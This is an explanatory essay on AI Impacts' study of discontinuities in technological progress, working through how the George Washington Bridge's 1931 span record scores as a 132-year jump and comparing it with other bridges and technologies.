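# Bridge span records and the George Washington Bridge as a discontinuity in technological progress

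## How did AI Impacts turn bridge records into years of progress?

The George Washington Bridge is a suspension bridge between New York City and New Jersey. Its main span, the longest stretch between two neighbouring supports, measured 3,501 feet (1,067 metres) when it opened in 1931. The Ambassador Bridge between the United States and Canada had set the previous record of 1,850 feet two years earlier. The George Washington Bridge added 1,651 feet to that record, whereas builders had taken 103 years to add the previous 1,273 feet.

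AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely effects of advanced AI, estimated that the jump equalled 132 years of progress at past rates. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace founded the group as a nonprofit in 2014, according to the EA Forum's *AI Impacts* entry. Bridges are an odd subject for such a group, but their history helps answer one of its larger questions about AI. Grace (2022) describes an online library of best-guess answers in which big questions rest on smaller ones. One big question is how likely AI is to leap forward suddenly at around human level. The answer depends partly on whether technologies in general progress by leaps, which the group investigates through the histories of single technologies.

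The bridge study is one of those histories. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) explains that the researchers wanted to find out how common sudden jumps had been in other technologies, use that frequency as a starting estimate for AI, and then adjust it with evidence about AI itself. They thought AI that arrived in a jump would be more likely to surprise people and to shift power between them. In that case, they thought, research on how to prepare would be worth more than research on when present trends would reach human level.

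AI Impacts defines a discontinuity as progress that arrives more than ten years earlier than expected from the previous trend. It calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large. The George Washington Bridge is one of ten events, across all the technologies in the project, that the group considered both large and a clear break with the past.

### Why the span, and how good the figures are

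The bridge data come from *Historic trends in bridge span length*, which AI Impacts put online in February 2020. The group studied spans because someone had suggested to them that spans had grown in jumps. They preferred span to total length for two reasons.

One reason is that span is a better sign of technical ability than total length. A government with enough money can make a bridge longer by adding more supports and more spans of the usual size, but money alone does less to lengthen a single span. The Danyang–Kunshan Grand Bridge, a railway viaduct in China, is 164.8 kilometres long, about eighty times the longest main span in the world, but building it did not require a record span. The other reason is that total length is ambiguous. Some measurements run from the start of the entrance ramp to the end of the exit ramp and others from shore to shore, whereas the distance between two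 towers is much less ambiguous.

AI Impacts took its figures from several Wikipedia lists, each for one type of bridge, added a few points from elsewhere, and merged five types into one series. It did not check the lists for accuracy, and where two pages disagreed about a length, it picked one arbitrarily. It found no single list that covered every type of bridge, and thought it quite possible that it had missed some lists for particular types. Any such gap is probably not serious for recent centuries, because suspension bridges have usually been the longest and the list of suspension records mentions the exceptions, which were arch bridges and cantilever bridges (whose rigid arms reach out from the piers). AI Impacts believed that its series included the longest bridges of any kind from about AD 500 onwards.

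The record also depends on what counts as a bridge. These lists seem to include footbridges. They exclude a cable car line with a span of 2,831 metres, which would otherwise hold the record.

This sloppiness matters more when the record was growing slowly. Published lengths for the George Washington Bridge differ by one foot, which equals about a month of progress at the rate of growth that preceded it. In the Middle Ages, when the record grew by less than a tenth of a foot a year, a one-foot error equals more than ten years of progress, enough to create a false discontinuity.

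### From feet to years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the procedure that the group used for every technology. It has five steps:

1. Choose a metric, meaning one quantity to follow through time. Here it is the length of the longest main span.
2. For each new record, choose the stretch of history that counts as the previous trend, and the shape of that trend.
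3. Take the average yearly rate of progress between the first and last points of that stretch.
4. Divide the gain that the new record made over the old one by this rate. The result is the number of years the old trend would have needed to produce the same gain.
5. Subtract the years that actually passed between the old record and the new one.

As a formula:

score in years = (new record − old record) ÷ past yearly rate − years since the old record

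The group illustrates the method with invented numbers. Suppose a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Subtracting the five years that have passed leaves 95 years, which is a moderate discontinuity, just short of a large one.

The second step involves most of the judgment. AI Impacts normally assumed that a trend was linear (a fixed amount of growth each year) or exponential (a fixed percentage each year) and did not search for curves that fit better. The researchers kept the old trend after one surprising jump, but after two in a row they usually concluded that a faster period had begun and measured from a new starting point. They used linear trends throughout for bridges, though their guidelines favor exponential ones in ambiguous cases.

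The third step is a crude calculation. It computes the rate from only the two end points, rather than from the slope of a line fitted through all the points.

Subtracting the years since the previous record prevents overdue growth from being counted as early progress. If a record stands for a century and a new bridge then adds exactly a century's growth at the earlier rate, the bridge scores zero because it has only returned the record to its earlier trend. The Menai Suspension Bridge in Wales opened in 1826 with a span of 577 feet, 128 feet more than a record that dated from 1430. At the earlier rate of about 0.24 feet a year, 128 feet is 542 years of growth. Subtracting the 396 years that had passed gives the bridge a score of 146 years.

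The thresholds of 10 and 100 years are the same for every technology and period, but the jump in feet needed to reach them depends on how fast the record was growing. When it was growing by 0.093 feet a year, a bridge had to add a little over nine feet to count as a century of progress, compared with more than 1,200 feet by 1929.

### The George Washington Bridge, worked in full

For this bridge the trend runs from the Menai Suspension Bridge in 1826 to the Ambassador Bridge in 1929.

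- Past progress: 1,850 − 577 = 1,273 feet in 103 years, or 12.36 feet a year.
- New gain: 3,501 − 1,850 = 1,651 feet.
- The gain in years: 1,651 ÷ 12.36 = 133.6.
- Years since the old record: 1931 − 1929 = 2.
- Score: 133.6 − 2 = 131.6, which rounds to 132.

The Brooklyn Bridge (1883), the Forth Bridge in Scotland (1890) and the Quebec Bridge in Canada (1917) all held the record at some time between the two end points. None of them affects the 12.36.

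Subtracting the two elapsed years again makes little difference, so nearly all of the gain counts as early progress. A forecaster in 1929 who drew a straight line from Menai through the Ambassador Bridge would have expected a span of 3,501 feet in about 2063.

### All eight discontinuities

AI Impacts found eight bridges that were more than ten years ahead of trend, four of them by more than a hundred years. The group's table gives each bridge's year, span and score. The version below adds the old record, the start of the trend and the past rate, using the values that reproduce each score.

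| Bridge | Opened | Main span (ft) | Old record (ft) | Trend starts | Past rate (ft a year) | Score (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chakzam Bridge, Tibet | 1430 | 449 | 236 (1377) | 27 BC | 0.093 | 2,230 |
| Menai Suspension Bridge, Wales | 1826 | 577 | 449 (1430) | 27 BC | 0.24 | 146 |
| Great Suspension Bridge, Switzerland | 1834 | 889 | 577 (1826) | 1377 | 0.76 | 403 |
| Wheeling Suspension Bridge, United States | 1849 | 1,010 | 889 (1834) | 1377 | 1.43 | 70 |
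| Niagara Clifton Bridge, United States and Canada | 1869 | 1,260 | 1,056 (1866) | 1826 | 11.98 | 14 |
| George Washington Bridge, United States | 1931 | 3,501 | 1,850 (1929) | 1826 | 12.36 | 132 |
| Golden Gate Bridge, United States | 1937 | 4,200 | 3,501 (1931) | 1826 | 27.85 | 19 |
| Akashi Kaikyō Bridge, Japan | 1998 | 6,532 | 4,630 (1981) | 1826 | 26.15 | 56 |

(The group writes of five separate periods of linear growth, and in the same sentence of three changes of trend. Three starting dates are enough to rebuild these eight scores.)

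The George Washington Bridge ranks fourth by score alone, far behind the Chakzam Bridge, a medieval chain suspension footbridge south of Lhasa that scored 2,230 years. The trend used to calculate Chakzam's score starts with a span of 105 feet in 27 BC and ends with a 236-foot stone arch built at Trezzo sull'Adda, Italy, in 1377. That is a gain of 131 feet in 1,404 years, or 0.093 feet a year. Chakzam added 213 feet to the record, which would have taken 2,283 years at that rate. Subtracting the 53 years between the Trezzo and Chakzam bridges leaves 2,230.

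The George Washington Bridge's gain in feet was almost eight times as large as Chakzam's, but its score is about a seventeenth as large. The difference comes entirely from the divisors, and Chakzam's is barely known. It is based on two data points fourteen centuries apart, and the earlier one is from well outside the period for which the group thought its list was complete. One missing bridge could change the result a great deal. For example, if the list included a 340-foot span opened in 1400, Chakzam's score would drop to roughly 630 years.

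AI Impacts' rule is to leave out a point when earlier data are probably missing, because an apparent jump would then not be very informative. Chakzam looks like such a point. The group scored it anyway but did not count it among the clear breaks.

Nineteenth-century scores depend heavily on where the trend starts. The Wheeling bridge added 121 feet to the record and scores 70 years. The Niagara Clifton Bridge, twenty years later, added 204 feet but scores only 14 years. AI Impacts measured the Wheeling bridge against a trend starting in 1377 and the Niagara Clifton Bridge against one starting in 1826. The later start excluded four and a half centuries of slow growth, which raised the average past rate from 1.43 to 11.98 feet a year.

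A big jump also lowers the scores of later bridges. The Akashi Kaikyō Bridge added 1,902 feet, more than the George Washington Bridge did, but scores only 56. By then the average since 1826 had risen to about 26 feet a year, because it included the 1931 jump, the Golden Gate Bridge and two smaller records. At the 1929 rate, Akashi Kaikyō would have scored 137. This is defensible, since someone forecasting in 1997 knew about the 1931 jump and should have expected more. But it makes the score a measure of how surprising a bridge was at the time, and a poor guide to the size of the engineering step.

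AI Impacts acknowledged much of this, writing that the series is not close to linear or exponential and that the choice of trend changes both the sizes of the discontinuities and which bridges qualify. When the researchers tried a few other straight lines, five of the eight bridges, including the George Washington Bridge, always remained discontinuities. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, called that bridge the only span that seemed clearly out of line with earlier ones.

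### The rise from 0.25 to 35 feet a year

Besides the eight jumps, AI Impacts reports that the general pace of growth in the record increased more than a hundredfold, from an average of 0.25 feet a year before 1826 to 35 feet a year after it, with no clear turning point.

The record span grew from 105 feet in 27 BC to 577 feet in 1826, an average of 0.25 feet a year, and then to 6,532 feet in 1998, an average of 34.6 feet a year. The second average depends heavily on two bridges, the George Washington and the Akashi Kaikyō, which account for 60 per cent of the growth in that period. From 1826 to 1929 the rate was 12.36 feet a year, as calculated above, so the acceleration visible by then was about fiftyfold.

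The right rate for judging the George Washington Bridge is 12.36 feet a year, because the method compares the bridge's gain of 1,651 feet with past progress as it looked in 1929. The rate of 35 feet a year includes that gain and the sixty-seven years after it. At that rate, the gain would come to 48 years of progress, or 46 after the subtraction, and the bridge would be only a moderate discontinuity.

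### Records since 1998

AI Impacts names the Akashi Kaikyō Bridge as the current record holder, which was true in February 2020. The 1915 Çanakkale Bridge, which crosses the Dardanelles in Turkey, took the record on 18 March 2022 with a span of 2,023 metres (6,637 feet), according to Guinness World Records' *Longest suspension bridge span*. It still had the longest central span of any suspension bridge in November 2026, according to *Maior ponte suspensa do mundo conecta dois continentes* (Sória, 2026).

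By the same method, the Turkish bridge is not a discontinuity. It beat the old record by 105 feet, which is three years of growth at the average rate for 1826 to 1998. Since 24 years had passed, its score is −21, meaning the record in 2022 was 21 years behind the trend. To be ten years ahead of the trend, the bridge would have needed a span of about 7,700 feet.

The Zhangjinggao Yangtze River Bridge, under construction in eastern China, will have a main span of 2,300 metres (7,546 feet), longer than the current record. Builders finished the main structure of one of its cable anchorages on 25 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *张靖皋长江大桥南航道桥南锚碇主体工程完工* (2026). The bridge should open in 2028, and a 2,180-metre span near Guangzhou is also due that year. If no other bridge takes the record first, the Zhangjinggao bridge will score 23 years under this method, a moderate discontinuity.

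That result is a little strange, because 7,546 feet in 2028 is almost exactly on the trend since 1826 when measured from the Akashi Kaikyō Bridge. Zhangjinggao gets 23 years because the Turkish bridge raised the record slightly in 2022, so the formula subtracts 6 years of waiting instead of 30. Subtracting elapsed time stops a late return to the trend from counting as a jump only if no bridge raises the record slightly in the meantime.

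## Was the George Washington Bridge a real break from the past, and what caused it?

The score of 132 years depends on AI Impacts' choice of a straight-line trend and a starting point in 1826. Other choices give scores from a few decades to almost three centuries. The bridge is well ahead of the trend in every case, but whether it counts as a large discontinuity is less certain.

On an exponential trend, the record grew by about 1.13 per cent a year between the Menai and Ambassador bridges. To find how long it would take to rise from 1,850 to 3,501 feet at that rate, divide the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two spans by the rate:

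ln(3,501 ÷ 1,850) ÷ 0.0113 = 56.4 years

Subtracting the two years that passed leaves 54 years, a moderate discontinuity.

AI Impacts published the linear score but also tabulated other measures that gave the exponential trend a 40 per cent weight for this bridge. With that weight, the ordinary weighted average of the two scores is 100.7 years, just above the 100-year threshold for the label "large". A 41 per cent weight would put it below the threshold. The weighted geometric mean, which a single high value affects less, is already below it at 92.4 years. The label therefore depends on using the linear score.

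There is a good argument for treating the earlier trend as linear, because growth was slowing. The record rose by 17.9 feet a year between the Menai and Brooklyn bridges, but by only 5.5 feet a year from Brooklyn to the Ambassador Bridge. AI Impacts tends to treat a curve as linear if it does not bend upwards. Neither a straight line nor an exponential curve from Menai to the Ambassador Bridge fits well, but the exponential fits worse. The line passes 314 feet below the Brooklyn Bridge's actual span, and the exponential passes 496 feet below it.

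The score also depends on the trend's starting date. In the table below, only the 132 is AI Impacts' published score. The others are new calculations that use the same formula and a trend ending at the Ambassador Bridge.

| Trend starts with | Span (ft) | Linear score (years) | Exponential score (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menai Suspension Bridge, 1826 | 577 | 132 | 54 |
| Great Suspension Bridge, 1834 | 889 | 161 | 81 |
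| Niagara Clifton Bridge, 1869 | 1,260 | 166 | 98 |
| Brooklyn Bridge, 1883 | 1,595.5 | 296 | 196 |

Each later start date raises the score because it leaves out some of the faster early growth. AI Impacts' choice of 1826 gives the lowest score of the four.

Counting only suspension bridges in the 1920s gives a lower score. TIME's *Science* column gave the span of the Bear Mountain Bridge, which opened across the Hudson north of New York City in 1924, as 1,623 feet. Over the five years from that bridge to the Ambassador Bridge, the suspension record grew by about 45 feet a year, and at that rate the George Washington Bridge scores roughly 35 years. But five years is a short period for estimating a trend, and this estimate ignores the Quebec Bridge, a cantilever that had held the overall record since 1917.

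Some accounts exaggerate the jump. Structure magazine's *Othmar Ammann's George Washington Bridge, NYC* describes the span as over twice the length of any previous suspension bridge, but it was 1.89 times the length of the Ambassador Bridge's span. The magazine's claim was correct in 1924, when Othmar Ammann designed the bridge. PDHonline quotes a February 1929 *Popular Science* article that correctly called the new span twice as long as the 1,750-foot one between Philadelphia and Camden. The Ambassador Bridge opened later that year.

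### Two meanings of "robust"

AI Impacts uses "robust" in two senses. In its study of bridges, it applies the word to the five that remained discontinuities when measured against other straight-line trends: Chakzam, the Great Suspension Bridge, Niagara Clifton, the George Washington Bridge and Akashi Kaikyō.

In the AI Impacts project as a whole, "robust" means that a researcher judged the jump to be a clear departure from an established trend. AI Impacts added this judgment because many jumps followed records too sparse or uneven to justify much confidence in any particular trend line. Among the bridge spans, only the George Washington Bridge is robust in this sense.

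The group noted its reasons for each of the five bridges. Chakzam is so old that the researchers could not tell what other bridges existed at the time. The Great Suspension and Niagara Clifton bridges had too few records before them to establish a clear trend, and Akashi Kaikyō's jump was within plausible noise. The George Washington Bridge's jump was larger than both the noise and the uncertainty about the trend. Grace called its span "clearly way out of distribution" and said the robust label reflected her own judgment.

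The group set no numerical threshold for this, but the series supports her. The largest single gain between 1826 and 1929 was the Brooklyn Bridge's 335.5 feet. The George Washington Bridge's gain was almost five times as large, and it was also the largest percentage gain since Chakzam in 1430.

The jump lowered the Golden Gate Bridge's score, as it did Akashi Kaikyō's. It raised the past rate from 12.4 to 27.8 feet a year, so the Golden Gate's 699-foot gain scored 19 years instead of 51.

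### Could engineers have built it earlier?

Grace was not sure why the span was so long. She suggested that the crossing might have been unusually valuable, and noted that the deck was unusually thin and followed a new theory of bridge design. Plans for the Hudson from about forty years earlier help separate these explanations, because they show that engineers already thought a span of about this length was possible.

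As early as 1869, the consulting engineers for the Brooklyn Bridge found no insurmountable obstacle to a suspension span of 1,600 feet "and even much greater", according to Scientific American's *The East River Bridge*. Gustav Lindenthal, an engineer who had built several bridges in Pittsburgh, later proposed a much longer span. Structure magazine (2014) dates his plan for a railway suspension bridge over the Hudson, with a central span of 3,000 feet, to 1886, but the University of Houston dates his first proposal to 1888.

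In the 1890s, engineers disagreed about whether a 3,000-foot span was feasible. Charles MacDonald, chief engineer of a rival company that wanted to build a cantilever bridge with a pier in the river, said it was not. The New York Chamber of Commerce opposed the pier and consulted Washington Roebling, who had overseen construction of the Brooklyn Bridge. According to Columbia University Libraries' *The Chamber of Commerce of New York*, Roebling called the span feasible and attributed MacDonald's doubts to inexperience with cable bridges. Roebling's former assistant estimated that the suspension bridge would cost about $13 million, compared with $11 million for the cantilever.

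Roebling's family firm sold bridge wire, so he had a financial interest in the question. Better evidence comes from three Army engineers, Raymond, Bixby and Burr, whom the Secretary of War asked in 1894 to find the longest practicable suspension span. In *Maximum Span Practicable for Suspension Bridges*, they arrived at 4,335 feet for a bridge with six railway tracks and called this figure conservative.

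They started with a cable that carried nothing but itself. At a third of its breaking strength, their safety limit, a steel cable could support its own weight over a span of 15,160 feet. On any shorter span it had strength to spare for a deck and traffic, in this proportion:

weight of cables ÷ total weight = span ÷ 15,160

The engineers thought that sixteen cables, each more than 21 inches thick, were the most that could conveniently work together. These cables would weigh 17,917 pounds per foot of span. The rest of the bridge became heavier as the span grew. At 4,335 feet, the total weight reached 62,656 pounds per foot, and the cables made up 29 per cent of it, the share that the formula allows at that length.

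Raymond and colleagues estimated that a 3,200-foot railway bridge over the Hudson would cost $23 million, excluding land and approaches, and judged that the traffic would justify the expense. A separate board of five engineers, appointed by the President, agreed that a single span across the river was safe and practicable. These conclusions rested on calculations, and the longest existing suspension span, the Brooklyn Bridge, was only half as long as the proposed one. But Raymond and colleagues used cautious assumptions, and the maximum span they calculated was more than 800 feet longer than the George Washington Bridge's.

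Stronger wire explains only part of the George Washington Bridge's jump in span. Structure magazine gives the strength of the bridge's wire as 230,000 pounds per square inch, which is about a third more than the 170,000 of the Brooklyn Bridge's wire. The magazine's claim that it was three times stronger than any earlier wire is therefore wrong. In 1894 the Roebling company, which later made the wire for the George Washington Bridge, told the Army engineers that it could already make suitable wire with a strength of 225,000, at a higher price. Later improvements in manufacturing made wires longer and more consistent, but only slightly stronger.

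### A lighter deck

The main problem with the older plans was their cost, and much of that cost came from making the deck stiff. A suspension bridge hangs its deck from cables, and a heavy train pulls the cables down where it stands and lets them rise elsewhere. Designers limited this movement with stiffening girders, which are deep frames that run along the deck and spread the load. In the Army engineers' plan for a 4,335-foot bridge, these girders weighed 25,202 pounds per foot of span, more than the cables and about four times as much as the traffic.

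Deflection theory allowed designers to use much less stiffening. Earlier calculations treated the shape of the cables as fixed, which left the girders to resist all the bending. But a cable that already carries a great weight is hard to pull out of shape. If a deck weighs far more than the vehicles on it, traffic barely changes the curve of the cables, so the deck needs less stiffness of its own. This effect increases with the length and weight of the span.

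The basic idea, that longer and heavier spans need less stiffening, was old. The French engineer Claude Navier observed it in 1823, and Ammann learned it from his teacher in Zurich, Wilhelm Ritter. The Austrian engineer Josef Melan developed the mathematics, and Leon Moisseiff applied it to New York's Manhattan Bridge, which opened in 1909 with a span less than half as long as the George Washington Bridge's. He later worked on the George Washington Bridge.

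According to Structure magazine, long suspension bridges normally had a deck depth of about 1/60 of the span. Ammann used 1/350, which reduces the deck depth for a 3,500-foot span from 58 feet to 10. The bridge opened without stiffening trusses, and the Port Authority didn't add a lower deck and the framework connecting it to the upper one until around 1960. The lighter design made a very long span affordable, though engineers had already thought one possible with the heavier design.

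### Cars, tolls and a wide river

Cars changed both what the bridge had to carry and who would pay for it. Lindenthal wanted to bring heavy trains into the middle of Manhattan. PBS's *Bridging New York* describes a design with six lanes of heavy rail traffic and four sets of lighter tracks, and says it failed repeatedly because it was so ambitious and expensive. Ammann left Lindenthal's project and designed a bridge mainly for road vehicles, farther north at 179th Street, where the river is narrower and both banks are high. He left room to add trains later.

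The financial panic of 1893 had made it hard to raise money for the earlier plans. In a letter quoted by Columbia University Libraries, Roebling wrote that so much capital was usually available for a single project during only several periods in a century. In 1921, New York and New Jersey created the Port of New York Authority, a public body that could raise that much by selling bonds and repaying them from tolls. A 1925 study found that a toll of 50 cents per vehicle would cover the bridge's cost within twenty-five years. Engineers' prediction of eight million vehicles a year at the opening proved accurate, and the tolls readily repaid the debt.

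The total cost was nearly $60 million. This is hard to compare with the Army engineers' $23 million because prices had changed and land was the largest expense in the final project.

Unlike the factors above, the river explains why the record jumped so far instead of rising in smaller steps. At the midtown sites the Army engineers considered, the channel was at least 2,800 feet wide between the lines beyond which piers could not extend. Shipping interests objected to a support in the channel, and firm ground in the middle was too deep for a foundation. A 2,300-foot span would have set a world record but would have been too short to cross the channel.

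Engineers could probably have built a span of this kind since the 1890s, but a lack of money and traffic delayed the jump until 1931. If investors had paid for the Army engineers' 3,200-foot bridge and it had opened in 1904, it would have scored about 70 years by AI Impacts' formula. The George Washington Bridge would then have added only 301 feet to the record and would not have been a discontinuity.

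### The Tacoma Narrows Bridge

The success of the George Washington Bridge encouraged designers to trust deflection theory too much. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened in July 1940 with a span of 2,800 feet, the third longest in the world. The state's engineers had planned stiffening trusses 25 feet deep, but Moisseiff persuaded the federal agencies funding the bridge to accept cheaper girders 8 feet deep.

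The Tacoma bridge had a depth-to-span ratio of 1/350, the same as Ammann's George Washington Bridge. But it carried only two lanes and was 39 feet wide, a third as wide as Ammann's bridge, so it had much less weight to hold it steady. Moisseiff had extended the theory to the sideways pressure of a steady wind, but had not accounted for flutter, in which a twisting deck changes the airflow around it so that the wind adds to each twist. On 7 November 1940, a wind of about 40 miles an hour set the deck twisting until it broke apart.

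Structure magazine notes that engineers of the time, including Ammann, did not fully understand aerodynamics, and credits the George Washington Bridge's great weight with keeping it stiff enough. The theory was right about the loads it covered, but it left out aerodynamic effects, which the bridge was heavy enough to survive.

### Could a forecaster have seen it coming?

Korzekwa (2020), in *Description vs simulated prediction*, distinguishes between using a discontinuity score to describe how technology progressed and using it to work out how wrong a forecaster at the time would have been. AI Impacts has concentrated on description, partly because it is hard to know what an imaginary forecaster would have thought.

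A description of past progress can also use later data. Korzekwa's example is steamships, whose progress might have looked exponential when aeroplanes first crossed the Atlantic but later proved to be linear. For bridges, an exponential curve from Menai in 1826 to Akashi Kaikyō in 1998 puts the Ambassador Bridge about 20 years behind schedule and the George Washington Bridge about 23 years ahead, so nearly half of the jump made up for earlier slow growth. A straight line between the same two bridges reaches about 4,210 feet in 1931, which puts even the George Washington Bridge behind trend. Hindsight does not settle the size of the break, because the later records do not follow a clear trend either.

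A forecaster, on the other hand, would have known about more than past records. Korzekwa points out that bridge building was spread around the world, and that probably nobody at the time had all the figures now available. A forecaster didn't need them in this case, because the plans were public. Ammann's design dates from 1924, and construction began in September 1927. A newspaper article from January 1929, Papers Past's *World's Biggest Bridge*, mentions laymen who still questioned whether such a long span was feasible. But anyone who followed the project could have expected a 3,500-foot span within a few years, while a straight line through past records would not have reached that length until 2063.

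Before 1924, it would have been much harder to predict when the bridge would open. A forecaster who read the Army engineers' report in 1894 would have had good reason to think such a span possible, but would have been wrong by more than three decades if they expected Lindenthal to build it soon. Funding was a better guide to the opening date than engineering plans. The Port Authority sold its first bonds for the bridge in December 1926, almost five years before it opened.

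## How often do technologies make jumps of this size?

The bridge study was one of 21 case studies in a wider search for sudden jumps in technology. AI Impacts started from around ninety suggestions. Some came from friends and readers, including people who answered questions on Facebook and Quora or responded to a bounty. The researchers found others by searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. As of December 2019, they had not examined, or not finished examining, around fifty of the suggestions.

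The case studies covered 38 trends, because researchers can measure one subject in several ways. Structure height alone accounted for four, including the tallest structure ever built and the tallest freestanding structure still standing at the time. AI Impacts found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years in these trends, 39 of them large. Only 14 were both large and robust, and they came from ten events, since one event can produce a jump in several trends.

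| Event | Year | What jumped | Trends affected | Score (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, Egypt | 2650 BC | Height of structures | 3 | over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1 | 2,085 |
| SS Great Eastern, a British steamship | 1858 | Size of ships | 2 | about 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1 | 1,335 |
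| Paris Gun, a German long-range gun | 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 1 | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of passengers and of military payloads across the Atlantic | 2 | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Bridge span | 1 | 132 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Energy of explosives for their weight | 1 | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of military payloads across the Atlantic | 1 | about 500 |
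| YBa2Cu3O7, a ceramic | 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material conducts electricity without resistance | 1 | 140 |

The bridge has the lowest score of the ten. According to Grace, explosives took about a thousand years to go from half to twice as effective as TNT by weight, and the first nuclear weapons were around 4,500 times as effective as TNT. The nuclear weapons score of 7,000 years assumes exponential growth, and a straight line through the same round figures gives about three million years. Unlike nuclear weapons, which are a large discontinuity on either trend, the bridge is a large one only on a linear trend.

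Some of the other events are less clearly discontinuities. The Great Eastern represents about 400 years of progress on an exponential trend. But warships of the period grew along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that climbs towards infinity at a fixed date, and on that curve the ship represents only 11 or 13 years. The trend before the Pyramid of Djoser is as thin as the one before the Chakzam Bridge, which Grace did not count as robust. The tallest known structures had grown from 5 to 13 metres in seven thousand years. But Grace required a larger jump where the earlier trend was more ambiguous, and the pyramid's was larger. At 62.5 metres, it was nearly five times as tall as the previous record, while Chakzam did not quite double the span record.

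Four of the ten events come from one narrow subject, the speed of crossing the Atlantic. According to Grace, the 1919 flight was a large jump because aeroplanes had been getting faster for sixteen years but could not compete for the record until they could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average for an ocean liner in 1909. With enough range, it would have been only six years ahead of the ships. By 1919 an aeroplane could cross at about four times the speed of the fastest liner, so the 1919 flight added all the gains since 1903 to the record at once.

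The Paris Gun is a closer parallel to the George Washington Bridge. Grace suggested that a gun able to fire a shell 25 miles high may have been feasible for some time, but that nobody thought it worth building until Germany wanted to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away.

### Jumps per trend, per year and per record

AI Impacts used these counts to calculate several frequencies, ranging from 0.1 per cent to 32 per cent. They differ because AI Impacts divided the number of jumps by a different quantity each time.

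Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, had at least one large robust discontinuity in the period for which the group had data. That period was two years for image recognition and more than ten thousand for the height of structures, so the 32 per cent does not refer to a fixed time span. Under looser definitions, 39 per cent of the trends had a large discontinuity, robust or not, and 53 per cent had a discontinuity of at least ten years.

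The other frequencies are rates per year, per data point and per unit of progress. The last column below shows the same measures for the bridge span record from 27 BC to 1998.

| Large robust jumps | All trends | Trends with at least one | Bridge spans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number per year | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.0005 |
| Share of new data points | 1.4% | 4.9% | about 5% |
| Share of total progress | 14% | 38% | 26% |

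If a trend has large robust jumps at a steady rate of 0.001 a year, the chance of at least one in any decade is about 1 per cent. That chance would reach 32 per cent over almost four centuries.

The yearly figure is an average of each trend's ratio of jumps to years, which can differ greatly from a pooled rate. Suppose one trend covers 100 years and another covers 10,000, and each has one jump. Their rates are 0.01 and 0.0001, which average to about 0.005. Pooling them gives two jumps in 10,100 years, or about 0.0002, which is roughly twenty-five times lower, because pooling weights each trend by its length instead of equally. AI Impacts puts the pooled rate of discontinuities in its own data at around 0.02 per cent a year, and warns that thousands of early years with poor data pull it down.

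The bridge series has the same problem. One jump since 27 BC gives a rate of 0.0005 jumps per year, but one jump between 1826 and 1998 gives 0.006, about twelve times as high.

Nine of the ten events happened between 1858 and 1987, so a rate averaged over millennia is a poor guide to modern times. The 38 trends together cover at most about 10,000 years since 1750, and 11 of the 14 large robust jumps fall in that period. The pooled rate since 1750 is therefore at least 0.001 a year per trend, five times the group's figure for all years. Grace cautioned that the concentration after 1800 could be due to better records. She also found no obvious increase since then. Seven of the nine robust events since 1900, including moderate ones, had happened by 1960.

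Of the new data points, 1.4 per cent were jumps. This is higher than the yearly rate because there are fewer new data points than years. The bridge series, for example, has about twenty records in two thousand years, one of which is a large robust jump.

The share of progress is higher still because a jump is by definition a large piece of progress. The George Washington Bridge alone accounts for 1,651 of the 6,427 feet that builders added to the record between 27 BC and 1998. Large robust jumps are rare, but on average they account for 14 per cent of the progress in a trend in this sample. Measuring progress in percentage growth instead of fixed units raises the average to 16 per cent.

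Because only 12 of the 38 trends had a large robust jump, a few judgments can change the result. If the George Washington Bridge did not count, the share would fall from 12 in 38 (32 per cent) to 11 in 38 (29 per cent). Dropping the Great Eastern as well would remove two more trends, and dropping the pyramid would remove another three, leaving 6 in 38 (16 per cent). Grace expected errors on roughly this scale, writing that she would be surprised if the list of events gained or lost more than three entries.

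The trends also overlap. The same pyramid produced the large robust jump in all three height trends that have one, and the 1919 flight produced the jumps in the Atlantic speed trends for passengers and for military payloads. Counted by subject, 9 of the 21 case studies (43 per cent) contain a large robust jump.

### Trends chosen because they looked jumpy

These figures come from a non-random sample. The researchers asked people for technologies that had leapt ahead, then chose measures that seemed likely to show the leaps. AI Impacts says the sample is probably "heavily skewed" towards large discontinuities. It says the aim was to learn how easy they are to find and when they arise. The group treats its frequencies as a loose upper bound for similar technological trends in general.

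The word "similar" matters because anyone can invent a measure that jumps. The group left out measures that nobody cares about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square, and near copies of measures already known to jump. For example, if explosive energy per gram jumps, so does explosive energy per gram divided by the number of people needed to set off the bomb. The upper bound therefore applies to technologies that people try to improve, not to every quantity that someone could plot.

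Other features of the data may make jumps look rarer than they are. Many of the series are short, so they have had little chance to show a jump. Old data are often too sparse for a jump to count as robust. For example, the group recorded a discontinuity in the number of books produced after the invention of the printing press, but the series has only one point every fifty or a hundred years, and Grace thought it unsurprising for such a series to stray a century from its trend. Book prices also fell sharply, but they had fallen about as far not long before, apparently when paper replaced parchment. Neither is among the ten events.

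The group may also have missed cases. Many proposed examples turned out to be continuous, and Grace at first took the shortage of good suggestions as a sign that jumps were rare. The researchers later received better suggestions and found many discontinuities where they had not been looking for any. Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common".

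The failed suggestions also help in judging the size of the bias. American deaths from syphilis show no discontinuity from penicillin, and their fastest fall came slightly before the drug could have been in wide use. Eli Whitney's cotton gin, which removed seeds from cotton, was at most a moderate discontinuity, and the group did not judge it robust. If fame is a weak guide to whether a technology jumped, then picking famous technologies presumably still inflates the frequency, but less than one might fear.

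### Fifty technologies from Wikipedia

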